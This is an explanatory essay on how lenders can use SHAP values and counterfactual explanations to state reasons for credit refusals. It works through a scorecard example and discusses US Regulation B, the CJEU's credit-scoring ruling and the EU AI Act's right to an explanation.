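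Suppose a lender gives points for payment record, length of credit history and card use (with more points for using less of the credit limit). It approves anyone with at least 60 points. One applicant gets 20, 10 and 20 points, for a total of 50, so the lender refuses the loan.

Because this scorecard only adds up the points for each factor, a factor's interventional SHAP value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average in the background data. The table uses everyone who applied as the background data first, and then only those the lender approved.

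| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | SHAP value | Average, approved applicants | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 24 | −4 | 36 | −16 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | −8 | 20 | −10 |
| Card use | 20 | 22 | −2 | 26 | −6 |
| Total | 50 | 64 | −14 | 82 | −32 |

The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the payment record if the comparison is only with approved applicants. The applicant has 20 points for payment record. In this example, approved applicants average 36 points, but half of all applicants are refused and average only 12, which brings the overall average down to 24. The applicant is therefore only 4 points below the average for all applicants, but 16 below the average for approved ones.

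US rules allow this kind of difference. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, describes two acceptable methods. A lender can identify the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose applicants who only just pass score 27, 15 and 20 points on average. The differences are then −7, −5 and 0, so the payment record comes first. The lender could lawfully give this applicant the main reason from either method.

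A letter giving two reasons would list the same two factors whichever group the lender chose. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful, so when a model uses many factors, the choice of group can determine which ones the applicant is not told about.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing the applicant with people close to the pass mark. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should show the applicant where they fell short. The scorecard supports this view, because comparing this applicant with all approved applicants gives card use a value of −6, even though they have as many points for it as people who just pass.

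### Turning features into reason codes

Lenders match factors to reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of residence". Several columns of data often belong under the same phrase. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a way to handle this at the US bank Wells Fargo. They treat factors that measure much the same thing as one player in the Shapley calculation. They then compare the refused applicant with one approved profile and divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the players, which gives interventional SHAP values with a single background example.

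Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card data with ten factors. One applicant had a predicted default risk of 86%. When they treated each factor as a separate player, the four largest contributions came from accounts 30 days late (1.85), the amount past due (1.71), length of credit history (1.57) and accounts 60 days late (0.98). A letter based on these numbers would give late payment as three of its four reasons. After they merged the ten factors into five, late payment contributed 4.48 of the 5.91 total, and length of credit history contributed 1.79.

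The merging has to come before the calculation, because the three separate values for late payment add up to 4.55, not 4.48. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a merged factor can also be too vague to name in a letter. For example, a large value for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is heavy use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit.

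There is a good case for choosing reasons this way. On a plain scorecard, SHAP values equal the differences that lenders look for under the official interpretation, if the lender uses the same comparison group. SHAP extends the method to models in which factors interact. Interventional values also fit the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, whereas conditional values can break it because they can be nonzero for features the model doesn't use.

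Nair and colleagues also want lenders to constrain their models so that, for example, more late payments never lower the predicted risk. If a constrained factor counts against an applicant, moving it towards the approved profile can't raise the predicted risk. The impossibility theorems about the direction of an effect therefore no longer apply to these factors, although the size of a contribution may still not match the effect of any single change. In the Wells Fargo example, the constraint covered six of the ten factors.

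Interactions can still keep the most useful reason out of the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. SHAP splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting card use alone would remove 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the applicant's credit record overstated their card use, the letter would give them no reason to check it.

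Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, the letter would leave out both. This problem led Štrumbelj and Kononenko to Shapley's rule.

### What the law requires

Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, the reasons it gives must be accurate but need not be detailed. They must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and they must include every principal reason, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the letter can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A separate US law requires lenders to pass on the main factors behind a credit score, but doing so doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons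 for the refusal.

In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the bureau confirmed that these duties also apply to complex models. The CFPB (2023) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if a black-box model makes those reasons hard to identify, and that ticking boxes on a form is not enough if the result misinforms the applicant. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, counts 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in court. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", gives general reasons for it, such as reducing the burden on companies, and says it will reduce enforcement.

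The circulars only interpreted the duty to give reasons. The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation remain in force, and none of them exempts complex models. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. Shanklin and colleagues report that this rule did not change the notice requirements. In late 2026, US lenders therefore have the same duty to give reasons as before, but less official guidance on how to meet it.

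The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar refusal in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by the company Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*).

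According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which handing over the algorithm would not do. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Companies can't simply refuse by citing trade secrets. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, an authority or court can receive the information and weigh the two sides' interests.

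Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the date for high-risk systems, including credit assessment systems, to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as applying to the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date appears to be unchanged. But the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether applicants can use the right before December 2027.

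None of these laws names SHAP or requires a particular method. Regulation B comes closest by giving two examples of acceptable methods, but it also allows any method that gives substantially similar results. The Court's suggestion about different personal data fits a counterfactual explanation better than a list of SHAP values, but companies may explain their decisions in other ways.

### What people want reasons for

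A letter giving reasons for a decision may comply with the law and still be of little use to the person who receives it. Kumar and colleagues argue that SHAP is not naturally suited to any of three purposes of explanation, which they take from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas: respecting people's dignity, showing them how to get a different result, and letting the public debate whether a rule is justified.

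If a lender owes an explanation simply out of respect, researchers have no obvious task on which to test it. Kumar and colleagues therefore ask whether SHAP resembles the explanations people give each other. They cite a review by Tim Miller, who found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP also makes a contrast, but usually with the average prediction. The refused applicant, who scored 50, wants to know why they fell below the pass mark of 60. With all applicants as the background, SHAP explains why they scored 50 rather than the average of 64. Perhaps nobody scored 64, since successful applicants average 82 and the others 46. A lender can largely avoid this problem by choosing a background with scores close to the pass mark.

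People are also selective about which causes they mention. Kumar and colleagues repeat an example about beetles whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When people explain why a beetle with both mutations has long wings and another beetle has normal ones, they prefer to mention the temperature. The temperature was necessary, whereas the beetle could have lost either mutation and still grown long wings. Kumar and colleagues object that the Shapley value splits the credit among all three causes, but it splits the credit unevenly. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. A letter that named only the top factor would give the reason people prefer, so whether a letter matches that preference depends largely on how many factors the lender lists.

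Kumar and colleagues point out that even a desirable comparison doesn't turn SHAP values into advice, because each value averages a factor's effect over the different orders in which factors can be added. On the scorecard, though, a factor adds the same amount in every order, so the applicant can use the values directly. Matching the payment record of a typical approved applicant would add 16 points, for a total of 66, which is enough for the loan. Matching the average credit history of all applicants would add only 8, for a total of 58. Someone whose letter compared them with all applicants could therefore fix the main problem it listed and still be refused.

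When explanations are meant for public scrutiny, Kumar and colleagues worry that people use feature rankings to confirm what they already believe. They cite fieldwork in a corporate data science team, where managers judged a model useful because its highly weighted features matched their business intuition. When other features surprised the managers, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math". Applicants are in a weaker position than these managers because each letter covers only one decision, and finding out whether a lender treats men and women differently requires seeing many decisions or having access to the model.

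The duty to give reasons might still deter discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues quote legislative history from the 1970s in which lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. That can work only if lenders can't substitute a harmless reason for the real one.

### When lender and applicant have opposed interests

Bordt, von Luxburg and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations made after the fact serve people poorly when the explainer and the recipient want different things. This can happen when a lender explains a refusal to an applicant, whereas a data scientist debugging a model and the colleague who built it both want an accurate explanation.

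Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, describes a later talk in which von Luxburg drew the same distinction. A company has little reason to reveal why it refused a loan, because applicants could then change just enough to be approved. Methods such as SHAP and LIME often give different explanations of the same prediction, and small changes to a model can alter those explanations. The company can therefore choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but still hides important information. According to Hullman, laws that guarantee a right to an explanation do not account for this.

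The invented lender has some of this freedom even with a simple scorecard. If it would rather cite short credit histories than its heavy penalty for late payments, it can compare applicants with everyone who applied. With a more complex model, it can also choose the value function, how to merge factors and the explanation method.

The argument is weaker where an outsider can check the explanation. An examiner with access to the model could recalculate the reasons for many refused applicants using one method and one comparison group, or change a stated factor and see whether the decision changes. The EU ruling helps by letting authorities and courts see information that a company wants to keep secret. Such checks work best if the lender must commit to its method in advance, because otherwise it can defend almost any plausible list of reasons.

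### Describing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, rather than dividing credit among the factors. Kumar and colleagues credit Wachter and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2017 and cite later work by Ustun and colleagues that searches only for changes a person could make. In its letter, the lender could tell the refused applicant that 30 points for payment record, instead of 20, would have been enough. The lender can confirm this by running the model once, and the applicant doesn't need to know anyone's average.

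But ten more points for credit history or card use would also have been enough, as would five more for each of two factors. The lender could choose the smallest change, but it would first have to decide how many months of credit history equal one percentage point of card use. Nair and colleagues add that applicants can improve some factors more easily than others, that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate from data, and that a comparison that differs for every applicant is hard to explain to customers. The opposed interests of lender and applicant are a problem here too, because the lender can choose which of several true counterfactuals to send.

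Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examined the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations and lists of principal reasons. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and another is that doing it won't affect anything else that matters. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income, for instance, will have spent less time with their current employer, which a lender may count against them. A third assumption is that the model will stay the same, but an applicant who spends a year earning ten more points may find that the pass mark has risen to 65.

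A counterfactual alone could also fall short of US law. If the letter lists only things the applicant can change, it might omit a short credit history, which the lender must disclose if it was a principal reason. A lender can avoid this by sending both the principal reasons, chosen by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed, and a few realistic changes that it has run through the model and found to be enough to change the decision.
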